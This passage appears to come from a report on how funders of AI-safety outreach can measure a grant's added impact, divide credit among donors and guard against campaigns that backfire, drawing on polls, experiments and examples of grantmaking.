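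In a poll on 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of respondents thought AI was advancing too fast. When it asked a similar question about three weeks later, the share was 71% among Democrats, 66% among Republicans and 59% among Independents, so the overall share must have been below 71%. A campaign launched between the two polls would have seemed to reassure people.

A line drawn through all these polls would rise eight points from February to May, then fall seven by September. Some of that movement comes from differences between the questions. In Pew's poll, 16% of respondents said they weren't sure, while 99% of AP-NORC's respondents chose one of its three substantive answers. These polls don't show that more people came to think AI was moving too fast during 2026. People may have started to care more about the issue or vote based on it, but asking whether AI is moving too fast wouldn't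 measure that.

Even a perfectly consistent series of polls would be too imprecise to measure one grant's effect. If a film raises support for a policy by 6 percentage points among 500,000 viewers, support among America's roughly 265 million adults rises by about 0.01 points. A campaign that persuaded a million people would raise it by about 0.4 points. Both changes are smaller than the margin of error, which is 2.9 points for an AP-NORC poll and about 4.1 points for the change between two such polls.

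The funder needs a comparison group that was exposed to the same news but not the campaign. What Works Growth's *Understanding additionality and deadweight* makes the same point about local economic policy, since local economies change even when the government does nothing. For online advertising, the simplest approach is to withhold the advertisements from a random tenth of the target audience and survey both groups. If an AI system breaks into a company that week, both groups will hear about it, so the news should not explain a difference between them. The staggered release across media markets works for the same reason.

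Funders who can't randomise could survey the public about something the campaign covered but the news didn't, such as the details of a little-known proposal. If knowledge of the proposal rises mainly where the campaign ran, while general concern rises everywhere, the campaign probably taught people about the proposal. That wouldn't show how much the campaign added to their general concern.

The effect measured in a controlled experiment on the film already excludes any change in the control group, so subtracting that change again would count it twice. But the control group may catch up later. If viewers learn something from the film in September and news coverage persuades the control group of the same thing by December, the film only brought the change forward by three months. That could be valuable before a November election but have almost no value afterward.

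### Asking people what brought them into the field

For recruitment grants, a funder can ask researchers what brought them into AI safety. A few people told Abramovitch that they had careers in the field at least partly because of Robert Miles's videos. Answers like these are useful because careers are much closer to the funder's goal than video views are, and because a survey can reveal influences that no website could track.

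One weakness of surveying people who joined the field is that their memories can be unreliable. People tend to build a neat story about how they chose a career, and a memorable presenter fits into it better than an advertisement or a link posted in a group chat. They may also forget a real influence, such as a short video that led them to the course that persuaded them. Such a survey would leave out anyone who watched a video and decided that AI safety was silly.

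Funders can double count careers when several projects influence the same person. Suppose a training programme surveys 200 new researchers and lets them name everything that influenced them. Forty name a video, 70 a book, 60 an online course and 90 a conference. If each project's funder claims everyone who named it, the funders together claim 260 careers from 200 people.

Many of these people would also have arrived without the video, only later. The UK government's housing research counts a result as additional if the intervention makes it happen earlier, which is a sensible way to treat them. Suppose that 8 of the 40 people who named the video would never have joined, and that the other 32 would have joined six months later. If a typical career in the field lasts ten years:

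additional years = (8 × 10) + (32 × 0.5) = 96

The simple count would have credited the video with 400 years, about four times as many. Six months could still matter a lot if the most important work has to happen soon, so the funder can give the earlier years more weight. Miles probably brought many careers forward, because someone who discovered the field through one of its few channels in 2018 might have found it through another in 2021.

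Training programmes can get better answers by asking people when they apply, while the memory is fresh. They should ask what else applicants have read or watched, and how likely they think they would have been to apply if they had never seen the video. People can't know this, but an answer of 90% is clearly different from one of 10%.

A randomised test would be stronger. An organisation could send the video to a random half of its mailing list and compare the number of applications from each half, but it would need a very long list. Even with 10,000 people in each half, the difference between 30 applications from people who were sent the video and 20 from people who weren't could easily be due to chance.

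### Credit when both funders were necessary

When several funders support the same project, their counterfactual estimates can also add up to more than the project's total impact. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example with two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. Project P needs both donations and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each.

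If P produces nothing unless both Alice and Bob give, each gets counterfactual credit for all 15 units of good, making 30 units of credit in total. If each donor tries to maximise counterfactual credit, both can end up funding P, because 15 is more than the 10 they would each get from funding Q or R, even though Q and R would have produced 20 units together.

The opposite can happen too. If either Newton or Leibniz had never lived, the other would still have invented calculus, so neither gets any counterfactual credit for it. Likewise, if two foundations were each ready to pay for the same film, neither gets any counterfactual credit for funding it.

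The *Shapley value*, from the branch of game theory that studies cooperation, divides the total without these problems. Imagine the donors arriving in a random order, and credit each one with the amount by which the total rises when they arrive. The average over all possible orders is the donor's Shapley value. With two donors:

Alice's value = ½ × (result with Alice alone) + ½ × (result with both − result with Bob alone)

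For project P, each donor's Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × (15 − 0), or 7.5 units. Projects Q and R would give them 10 each, so donors who try to maximize Shapley value choose the better pair. Under the same method, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for inventing calculus.

The method can also account for money that a grant frees for other uses. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $1 million on bed nets, and a government agency that would have spent $500,000 on them funds something half as valuable instead. Together they do as much good as $1.25 million spent on bed nets. Counterfactual credit is $750,000 for the charity and $250,000 for the agency, which leaves $250,000 unassigned. The Shapley values are $875,000 for the charity and $375,000 for the agency, which add up to the full $1.25 million.

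But a donor who follows Shapley values carelessly can make a bad decision. Suppose Bob has already given $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can now produce 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q. If she calculates her share as though Bob's decision were still open, she gets 7.5 for P and 10 for Q, so she chooses Q and produces 5 fewer units than she could have. She should treat Bob's payment as settled. She is then the only person with a decision to make, and her Shapley value equals her counterfactual credit.

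Other funders' decisions are often less settled than they seem. If one foundation always waits for others to commit and then claims the whole result, the others will learn to wait too. Funders would do better to discuss their plans and look for the set of grants that achieves the most in total.

Shapley values also depend on how the funder counts the participants. Sempere imagines a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders for a government vaccination programme. The charity's cost per vaccination credited to it is $0.40 if the government counts as one participant, and $2.20 if the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. A film's funder would get half the credit if the studio counted as one indispensable participant, but only a ninth if it counted as eight indispensable people. Shapley values are therefore most useful for preventing several funders from claiming the same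 result in their annual reports. A funder should use the counterfactual estimate to decide whether to make a grant, and include any money the grant frees for other uses.

### Average returns and the next dollar

Even an accurate estimate of what past grants added doesn't show what another dollar would achieve, as Abramovitch acknowledged in the comparison of YouTube channels.

Readers of Coefficient Giving's post on its effective-giving grants debated how much average and marginal returns can differ. One imagined an organisation that gets a return of 10 on the first 80% of its budget, nothing on the next 10%, and −1 on the last 10%. Its average return is 7.9, but a donor who pays for the last 10% does harm.

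Another reader described the reverse, where additional money does better than the average. An organisation with £200,000 spends £10,000 on a basic website and the rest on advertisements that bring in four times their cost, for an average return of 3.8. With £500,000, it can afford a £100,000 website that raises the return on advertisements to six and the average return to 4.8. The extra £300,000 brings in £1.64 million, a return of about 5.5.

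More money might let a video channel hire a second animator and double its output, or the channel might have used its best ideas already. The funder should ask what the channel would do with half the grant, with all of it and with twice as much, and judge what each increase would add. It shouldn't assume that a partial grant from another funder means more money would be wasted. Coefficient Giving often caps its share of an organisation's budget to encourage other donors, and says it still expects the organisation to meet its standard at the full budget.

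### Betting on hits

Averages are even less reliable when results are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few projects account for most of the total. Suppose a funder makes 20 film grants of $200,000 each. Nineteen of the films add 10,000 hours of viewing each, and one adds 2 million. That one film accounts for 91% of the added hours, and the average cost per added hour is $1.83 with it and $20 without it.

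In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued for *hits-based giving*. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of philanthropy's impact, and was willing to support work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. On this view, a funder that rejects every film likely to fail will also reject most of the films that could become hits.

Hits are hard to predict. The *AI 2027* video got 8.9 million views, though even its makers expected at most 50,000. A funder may well be right to support the same people again after a hit, but the next grant will usually achieve less. The most successful of 50 videos was probably unusually lucky with its topic, its timing and YouTube's recommendations.

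Suppose comparable videos typically get 100,000 views, and an applicant's last one got 10 million, or 100 times as many. If the funder thinks skill and luck each explain half of that difference on a logarithmic scale, it should expect the applicant's next video to get about 10 times the usual number, with a typical result of 1 million views. If about two-thirds of such videos would land within a factor of three of that figure, the average is about 2 million, because there is some chance of another hit. A funder that budgets for another 10 million views would probably be disappointed.

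The grant may also be less necessary after a hit video, because other donors and sponsors will have noticed it and will be more likely to fund the next one.

### When rare hits excuse every failure

The most serious objection to hits-based giving is that funders can use it to excuse any result. A funder with 30 failed films can say that failure was part of the plan and that the hit is still to come. Since the final goal is a lower chance of catastrophe, which nobody can observe, the funder may never have to admit that it was wrong. The funder can also decide afterwards that whichever film did best was the hit.

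A claim about how often grants produce hits can be tested against the whole set of grants. If one film in ten is a hit, the chance of getting none in 30 is about 4%. If the true rate is one in 50, the chance is about 55%. A funder who began by thinking the two rates equally likely, and then saw 30 films without a hit, should think there is about a 7% chance that one in ten was right. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of the actual rate, which would let donors check whether the strategy was working.

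If a funder expects a strategy to succeed very rarely, a run of failures is only weak evidence against it. A funder who expects one hit in 1,000 grants would learn almost nothing from 30 failures, and few outreach funders will ever make 1,000 grants. A funder who expects such rare hits has to name earlier signs of success, such as unusually high watch time or applications from strong candidates, and accept that the absence of these signs counts against the strategy.

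All of this depends on writing forecasts down before the release. For the $200,000 film, the record might look like this:

| Forecast | Written before release | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Another donor would have paid | 60% | Follow up similar projects that the funder rejected |
| Hours watched in six months | 50% chance of 20,000–120,000, and 5% chance of more than 1 million | The platform's watch-time data |
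| Viewing taken from similar channels | 30% | Survey viewers and ask those channels for their figures |
| Applicants to training programmes who name the film | 80% chance of 0–5 within a year | Application forms |
| Definition of a hit | More than 1 million hours, or at least 20 such applicants | Fixed in advance |

As the record grows, the funder can learn how far to trust its forecasts. The *Green Book* requires officials to correct for optimism by adjusting costs, timescales and benefits, preferably using the average error in their organisation's past forecasts. For viewing forecasts, an outreach funder should use the median error instead, because one result like the *AI 2027* video, which got at least 178 times its forecast, would make a long list of overoptimistic predictions look too cautious on average. If the median film got 40% of its predicted hours, the funder should multiply the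 next prediction by 0.4 and consider the chance of a hit separately.

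## How outreach can backfire

Outreach *backfires* when it moves the world away from the funder's goal. A film about AI could make its viewers less willing to act, turn one political party against safety testing, or inspire a rich viewer to start an AI company. Abramovitch's formula accounts for such harm with negative alignment scores, but a funder still has to work out which harms are likely. There is little evidence for some of the harms that people warn about most often.

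### Messages that push people the wrong way

The US government spent nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004 on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which used television, radio and other media to discourage drug use. Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008) evaluated the campaign, as Congress required, in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*. They surveyed a national sample aged 9 to 18 at home four times over five years, interviewing 8,117 young people in the first round and 5,126 in the last. Respondents heard most of the questions through headphones and answered on a touch screen, so nobody else in the room would know what they said about marijuana.

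Hornik and Jacobsohn (2009), in *The Best Laid Plans*, report that the anti-drug campaign reached its audience, with the typical respondent remembering two to three ads a week. But marijuana use stayed the same between 2000 and 2004 and didn't vary with exposure. Some results even suggested that the ads had backfired. Among young people who had seen fewer than four ads a month, 82.3% said in the next survey round that they definitely intended to avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who had seen 12 or more. Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that constant advertising against marijuana may have implied that everyone else was smoking it. A film about AI could similarly discourage viewers from contacting politicians about it by dwelling on how few people ever have.

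The evidence that the campaign did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. Exposure to the ads wasn't randomized, so teenagers who saw more of them may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Most analyses found no effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on starting marijuana use ran from no effect to a clear increase. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reviewed the evaluation and described the unfavourable effects on first use as "limited".

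The government later relaunched the campaign as "Above the Influence", with ads that linked avoiding drugs to independence. *Exposure to the Above the Influence antidrug advertisements and adolescent marijuana use* (2011) compared 210 media markets. Where the ads ran more often, eighth-grade girls had about a third lower odds of having used marijuana in the past month. The study found no significant link among boys or older girls, so part of that result could be chance. Slater and colleagues also found less marijuana use among teenagers who had seen the new ads, and wrote that the possible harm from the earlier version was not evident in the new one (quoted in Drug War Facts' *Evaluation of Revamped Media Campaign*). If the old ads did cause harm, changing the message may have been enough to end it, and a funder can test messages before paying to broadcast them.

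Randomised trials provide a clearer case of harm. Programmes such as Scared Straight took teenagers who had broken the law, or seemed likely to, into prisons to see life inside and meet inmates. Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* found nine trials with 946 participants, run between 1967 and 1992. In the seven trials with usable official records, the odds of offending afterwards were 1.68 times as high for teenagers who visited as for those who didn't, with a confidence interval from 1.20 to 2.36. If 30% of those who didn't visit later offended, about 42% of those who did would have offended. Removing the trials with the weakest methods didn't change the conclusion.

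The lesson from these trials is that a frightening programme can look sensible, keep running for decades and still make things worse. Without a comparison group, staff could easily have counted every visitor who stayed out of trouble as a success. The trials don't predict what a film about AI would do, because watching a video at home is very different from spending a day among prisoners.

### The "backfire effect" that mostly failed to replicate

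Psychologists use "backfire effect" more narrowly, to mean that people believe a false claim more strongly after reading a correction. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them. Many communicators concluded that facts only harden opponents' views.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested whether corrections backfire, using five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues. They chose polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely, but no correction produced it. Poynter (2016) reported that an earlier draft, which covered 36 issues, found backfire on only one, the original question about Iraq. In the final results, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved the accuracy of liberals'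 beliefs on 85% of issues and conservatives' on 83%.

So a funder has little reason to fear that accurate facts about AI will make sceptics believe the opposite. But Wood and Porter measured only whether people accepted a fact, not whether they trusted the speaker afterwards or supported a new law, and a viewer can accept every fact in a film and still resent its tone.

### Fear, and what to do about it

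Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Research on frightening messages in general is more encouraging. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total and found that, on average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This puts the average person who received the message ahead of about 61% of the comparison group.

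Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested the theory that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones because people tune them out, but the data didn't support it. They found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. However, they looked at averages over groups of studies, and a single badly made message can still do harm. Only 9% of the articles were unpublished, and researchers may be less likely to publish a test that went wrong. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, cautions in PsyPost's *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015) that the effect is small and that teaching people the skills they need will usually work better than fear alone.

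Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages worked better when they told people what they could do. They did not find that messages without such advice backfired, which some theorists had predicted. Messages also worked better when they asked for a one-time action, such as getting a vaccination, than when they asked for a lasting change of habit.

A message can reassure people by saying that an action works ("this vaccine prevents tetanus") or that they are able to take it ("you can easily choose a secure password"). *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two separately across 158 comparisons. Frightening messages had more effect when they said that the action works, but saying that people were able to take it made no detectable difference. Only 15 of the comparisons were new, so the analysis doesn't independently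 confirm the earlier one.

A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it, but nobody can honestly promise that a letter to a senator will prevent an AI catastrophe. A film can still truthfully make a smaller claim. In the Michigan experiment, for example, calls from constituents made legislators more likely to vote for a bill. A filmmaker with 20 seconds to spare at the end should probably use them to describe a result like that, rather than to assure viewers that writing takes only two minutes.

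### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The charge is that warnings about extinction distract from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. Funders who care only about catastrophe should still take the charge seriously, because groups that work on present harms could help pass a law, but will be less willing to if they think the funder's films are hurting their cause.

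Hoes and Gilardi designed their three headline experiments to test this. Participants rated whether AI could cause present harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how serious they would be.

| Effect of existential headlines on views of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (five-point scale) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (ten-point scale) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
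| Their impact if they happen (ten-point scale) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The −0.42 came very close, and is the only result that fits the charge. But it came from an experiment with 3,000 people, and the next experiment, with 4,800, found a small change in the other direction. In the third experiment, people in every group still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another. The results give that view some support but don't establish it.

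Even if people can worry about both extinction and bias, outreach about extinction may compete with work on bias for news coverage, legislative attention and funding. A legislative committee may hold only one hearing on AI in a given month, and a foundation that moves $1 million to work on extinction has $1 million less for work on bias. The experiments weren't designed to measure this competition. A funder could look for it by counting the stories a newsroom publishes on each subject before and after a grant.

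### When one party adopts the cause

Climate change shows how a scientific warning can become a partisan issue. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called it a major threat to the United States. A common explanation is that industry-funded campaigns spread doubt. *Party Cues in the News* (2021), a study of decades of American news coverage by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, offers another. Democratic politicians appeared in climate stories more often than Republican ones, and scepticism among Republican voters tended to grow after Democrats became more prominent in the coverage. Many Republican voters seem to have seen Democrats' support for the cause as a reason to reject it.

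The timing doesn't prove that the coverage caused the scepticism. A fight over a climate bill, for instance, could have both put more Democrats on the news and turned Republicans against the bill. But if Merkley and Stecula are even partly right, a sincere and accurate message can do lasting damage when the wrong people deliver it too often.

AI hadn't split the American parties in this way by mid-2026. In a YouGov poll from around the start of June, Democrats were only five percentage points more likely than Republicans to think AI was advancing too fast, a far smaller gap than on climate change. The poll may understate the partisan divide, because people who agree that AI is moving too fast can disagree about whether the government should act.

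There are also early signs of a partisan split over AI safety. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes AI safety experts as "a partisan class" and connects the field to a researcher who once proposed limits on Donald Trump's Facebook account. The foundation is an advocacy group that campaigns against online censorship, and its readers are unlikely to read a technical paper on testing before taking a side.

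An average rise in support can hide a growing partisan split. Suppose a film raises support for outside testing by 8 points among Democrats and lowers it by 4 points among Republicans. If the two groups are the same size, support rises by 2 points overall, and the grantee can truthfully report a success. But most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the US Senate, which usually means winning over senators from both parties. A funder who wants a law might do better with a film that raises support by only 1 point in each party.

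### When the funding becomes the story

Outreach can also draw attention to the people who pay for it. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, attacked what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase implying that a small group of donors is manufacturing concern about AI. Fortune covered the charge in November 2025. In October 2026, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longstanding critic of the field, published a map of its funding. The Foundation for Freedom Online describes a loop in which safety groups publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise the journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives those groups more power.

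The critics are right that the money is concentrated. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporting fellowships and makes grants to newsrooms. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about $26 million in donations to it, 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, both of whom also fund AI safety work. This alone doesn't support the critics' conclusion, because a shared funder is a reason to check a story but isn't evidence that it is false. An accurate story may suffer most, because opponents who can't find a mistake in it can still point to the donor.

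In October 2026, the Tarbell Center announced that it would give newsrooms and media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described the centre as "close to the AI safety movement". NPR, the American public radio network, received $250,000 for a team that covers politics, money and power. Another $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a show that the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with NPR. The centre's earlier grants to individual reporters had ranged from $1,000 to $20,000, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. A newsroom can do without $20,000 much more easily than the salaries of a whole team.

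### What a firewall can and can't do

An editorial firewall is a rule that keeps funders from influencing what a newsroom publishes. Cillian Crosson, the Tarbell Center's executive director, says the centre has two, one between its donors and its work and another between the centre and the newsrooms it supports. The centre names every donor who gives more than $10,000, while Poynter, a journalism school and research organisation, names those who give $50,000 or more. The centre also asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose told Semafor that the centre hadn't interfered when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer. This is first-hand evidence of a sort, but Roose's new show depends partly on the centre's money.

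Other organisations apply the rule differently. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires donors to accept the editorial independence of the newsrooms it supports, and bars money from political parties and candidates. AP, the news agency, reviews each foundation's commitment to editorial independence before taking its money.

A firewall of this kind can stop a donor from changing a story, but not from influencing which subjects get reporters. The Tarbell Center has said it wants AI to be covered with at least as much urgency as climate change, and it hopes every major newsroom will have a team that understands the large-scale risks. A newsroom that takes money for an AI team will publish more about AI, even if the donor never contacts the editor. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists fairly broad priorities for the new fund,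 including lobbying, labour markets, China, AI's "transformative potential" and scrutiny of the leading AI companies. That breadth weakens the charge that the money only funds alarming coverage, but the centre still chose the subjects.

Disclosure lets readers make up their own minds, but naming a donor without giving its rough share of the funding can lead them to overestimate or underestimate the donor's role. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that NBC told its audience that the Tarbell Center paid a fellow's salary and was partly funded by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In Manifund's records, FLI accounts for less than 1% of the centre's funding.

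Funders can accidentally breach the firewall between themselves and a newsroom through how they evaluate its work. If a funder scores each article by how far it agrees with the funder's message, and the newsroom knows that renewal depends on the score, the funder is influencing the coverage without speaking to an editor. Funders of journalism should therefore score accuracy, depth of reporting and readership, not agreement. They also have to accept that some of the best reporting they pay for will be about them. Critics will notice if a newsroom investigates lobbying by AI companies but never lobbying by AI safety groups.

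### When warnings attract builders

Outreach that warns people AI could destroy humanity also tells them that AI could become extremely powerful. Some of them then want to build it, either for profit or because they would rather control it themselves.

The best-known precedent is a letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. Written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, it warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be working on them. Roosevelt set up a committee that October, and the United States had the bomb within six years. Germany never came close to building one, and Einstein later regretted signing. Historians give the letter only part of the credit, because the committee did little at first and a British report in 1941 did more to persuade American officials that a bomb was practical.

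Outreach about AI has also backfired. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, met their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference run by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. OpenAI began in 2015 partly because Elon Musk and Sam Altman feared what would happen if Google developed powerful AI alone. In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously.

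One reply is that all this would have happened anyway. Neural networks began to win image recognition contests in 2012, graphics chips kept getting faster, and Google had strong commercial reasons to invest. Altman also had a motive to tease a critic. The warnings may have brought some projects forward by a year or two. They may equally have led those companies to hire safety researchers earlier, and nobody has a good way to estimate either effect.

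The risk of accelerating AI development also depends on the audience. The early warnings circulated among a few hundred technologists and investors when hardly anyone else thought general AI was possible. Companies now spend enormous sums on AI every month, so a film released to the public in 2026 is unlikely to alert an investor who hadn't heard of it. Acceleration therefore seems a small risk with a general audience. The risk is more serious when a funder pays for dinners with company founders or briefings for military officials, especially if the message is that whichever country builds superintelligence first will dominate the rest, which is close to the message of Einstein's letter.

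### Warnings that don't come true

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. They didn't, and opponents of environmental regulation have quoted the book ever since. AI safety campaigners risk giving their opponents similar material whenever they predict a disaster by a specific date.

It is less clear how much false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern states, found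 that residents didn't know how often their local warnings were false, and that the actual rate in their county didn't predict whether they took shelter.

Warnings about AI are easier to hold against the person who made them because they come with a name and often a video. In the worse ending of the scenario in the *AI 2027* video, AI kills humanity in 2030. But many of the video's 8.9 million viewers will remember only the year in the title, and once 2027 has passed, some of them may conclude that the whole subject was hype.

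Even a well-calibrated warning will usually look wrong for a while. Suppose a researcher correctly says that there is a 10% chance of a major AI disaster each year. The chance of five years without one is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so after five years the warning will more likely than not look like a false alarm. A film can reduce the damage by stating its warnings as probabilities and by including a few less dramatic predictions that viewers can check within a year or two. If those come true, the film will lose less credibility during the years without a disaster.

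### The most optimistic funder decides

A single funder can pay for a film, but the result affects the whole field. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this danger in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, it happens as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea. That person tends to be the one who most overestimates its value, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimates the item's worth.

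Suppose five funders consider the same film without talking to each other. Each has a 20% chance of approving it if it would do more harm than good, and an 80% chance if it would do more good than harm.

| Rule for going ahead | Chance that a harmful film appears | Chance that a good film appears |
|---|---|---|
| Only one funder exists | 20% | 80% |
| Any of the five can pay | 67% | almost 100% |
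| Three of the five must agree | 6% | 94% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

A harmful film is more than three times as likely to get funded when five funders decide independently as when there is only one, even if all of them are equally careful. Requiring a majority vote removes most of this risk and rejects few good films. Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic funder could block good films.

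A funder can use this without a formal vote by asking who else has considered the film. If the funder likes the film but four others with equally good judgment have turned it down, then by the numbers above it is 64 times as likely to be harmful as good, assuming the two were equally likely at the start. Real refusals are much weaker evidence, because funders also turn films down when they have run out of money or don't fund video. If each refusal is only twice as likely for a harmful film as for a good one, the odds of harm fall to 4 to 1. That is still high enough that an enthusiastic funder should ask the others for their reasons.

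Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position talk to each other, or lean towards what the group as a whole would choose. But the group may be wrong. AI safety donors spent years on elite institutions while doing little to reach the public. If most of them were mistaken, a rule of deferring to the majority would have stopped the first funder to try something else. The example also assumes that the five funders make their mistakes independently, but in a small field where everyone reads the same articles, a majority can easily share a mistake. Deference makes the most sense when a film could do irreversible damage, and much less for a cheap pilot that 2,000 people will see.

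### Safeguards for each kind of harm

No single check covers all of these risks. For example, a survey experiment can show that a film annoys Republicans, but it can't show that a newspaper is about to write about the film's donor.

| Kind of harm | Check before release | Reason to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|
| The message moves people the wrong way | A randomised test that includes sceptics | Support or willingness to act falls |
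| Distraction from present harms | Questions about those harms in the same test | Concern about them falls, and falls again in a second test |
| Polarisation | Separate results for each party | Support falls in either party |
| Exposure of the funder | A public list of donors and amounts, and a written firewall | A donor asks to see or change a story |
| Acceleration | A question on whether companies should build AI faster | More viewers say yes |
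| Lost credibility | Review by outside experts, including a critic | A central claim turns out to be false |
| One funder's mistake | A call to other funders who have seen the proposal | Most of them expect it to do harm |

Film teams usually test their work on people who are likely to enjoy it, but a funder looking for backfire needs to test it on the people most likely to dislike it. Detecting a 5-point fall in support among Republicans takes about 3,140 Republicans. Recruiting them directly is far cheaper than finding them in a general sample, which would need about 10,500 participants if three in ten were Republicans. Detecting a 5-point widening of the gap between the parties would take about 12,500 Democrats and Republicans in total, because that comparison combines the errors of two separate estimates.

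Before it sees any results, the funder should choose two or three groups to examine. If it looks at ten groups that the film doesn't affect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change, and half of these false alarms will look like harm.

For outside review, a funder should pay someone who disagrees with the film's conclusion to look for factual errors, misleading titles and dates that could embarrass everyone later. The reviewer shouldn't have a veto, since a determined critic would always use it, but the funder can require a written answer to each objection. The funder should also consider how the film would look in a hostile article that named the donor in its first sentence. If that would embarrass the donor, hiding the grant is a poor solution, because grant databases and reporters make it hard to keep secret.

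A stopping rule is much easier to apply to a film's promotion than to the film itself. Once a film is online, other people can copy it, so withdrawing it may just attract attention. The funder of the $150,000 film could hold back $40,000 for advertising until the test on sceptics is complete, and agree in writing not to spend it if support for outside testing falls by more than 2 points in either party. The agreement should also name someone who didn't champion the grant to make the decision. An advertising campaign planned for several states can begin in one of them.

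## Matching the evidence required to the size and risk of the grant

For small grants, testing every film on sceptics, hiring outside reviewers and surveying viewers a month later would cost more than the grants themselves. AI safety funders mostly do little formal evaluation and rely on the judgment of a few people they trust.

### How AI safety funders decide now

At Coefficient Giving, a staff member usually finds a promising person or group, investigates for one to three months, and then asks senior colleagues for approval. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* says this takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. Certain senior staff can recommend "discretionary" grants without the standard approval. After paying, staff commonly ask for updates every six months but don't require written reports by default. The effort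 rises with the size of the grant, but staff put much more of it into investigating the applicant than into measuring what the work achieves.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed six considerations: theory of change, track record, strategic judgment, risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Coefficient Giving didn't assign them weights and said its staff evaluate applications "holistically". First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year, with renewal once there was evidence of success.

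In regranting, a funder gives named individuals a budget each and lets them spend it. Thirteen regrantors at Manifund gave away $2 million in 2025, according to its *Regranting in 2026*. Manifund checks only that a grant is legitimate, legal and within its mission. Its *Where regrantors give* publishes each regrantor's reasons. One of the larger grants was $100,000 for a feature film about "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose their influence to AI systems. Gavin Leech, who gave $97,000 of it, wrote that the team made "some of the only AI art I admire" and worked far more cheaply than traditional studios. Those are reasons to expect a good film at a low price, but they don't cover what the film should change.

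Other funders turn judgments into numbers. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager assessed each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add scores. The fund paid if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. Its managers have since decided to close it. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. Some of them will take part in Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank projects and each donor chooses which evaluators to follow. Its first round is expected to give $15 million to $25 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the same system for a 2026 round of $20 million to $40 million. Its evaluators must skim every eligible application but need not evaluate each one fully.

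### The argument over formal criteria

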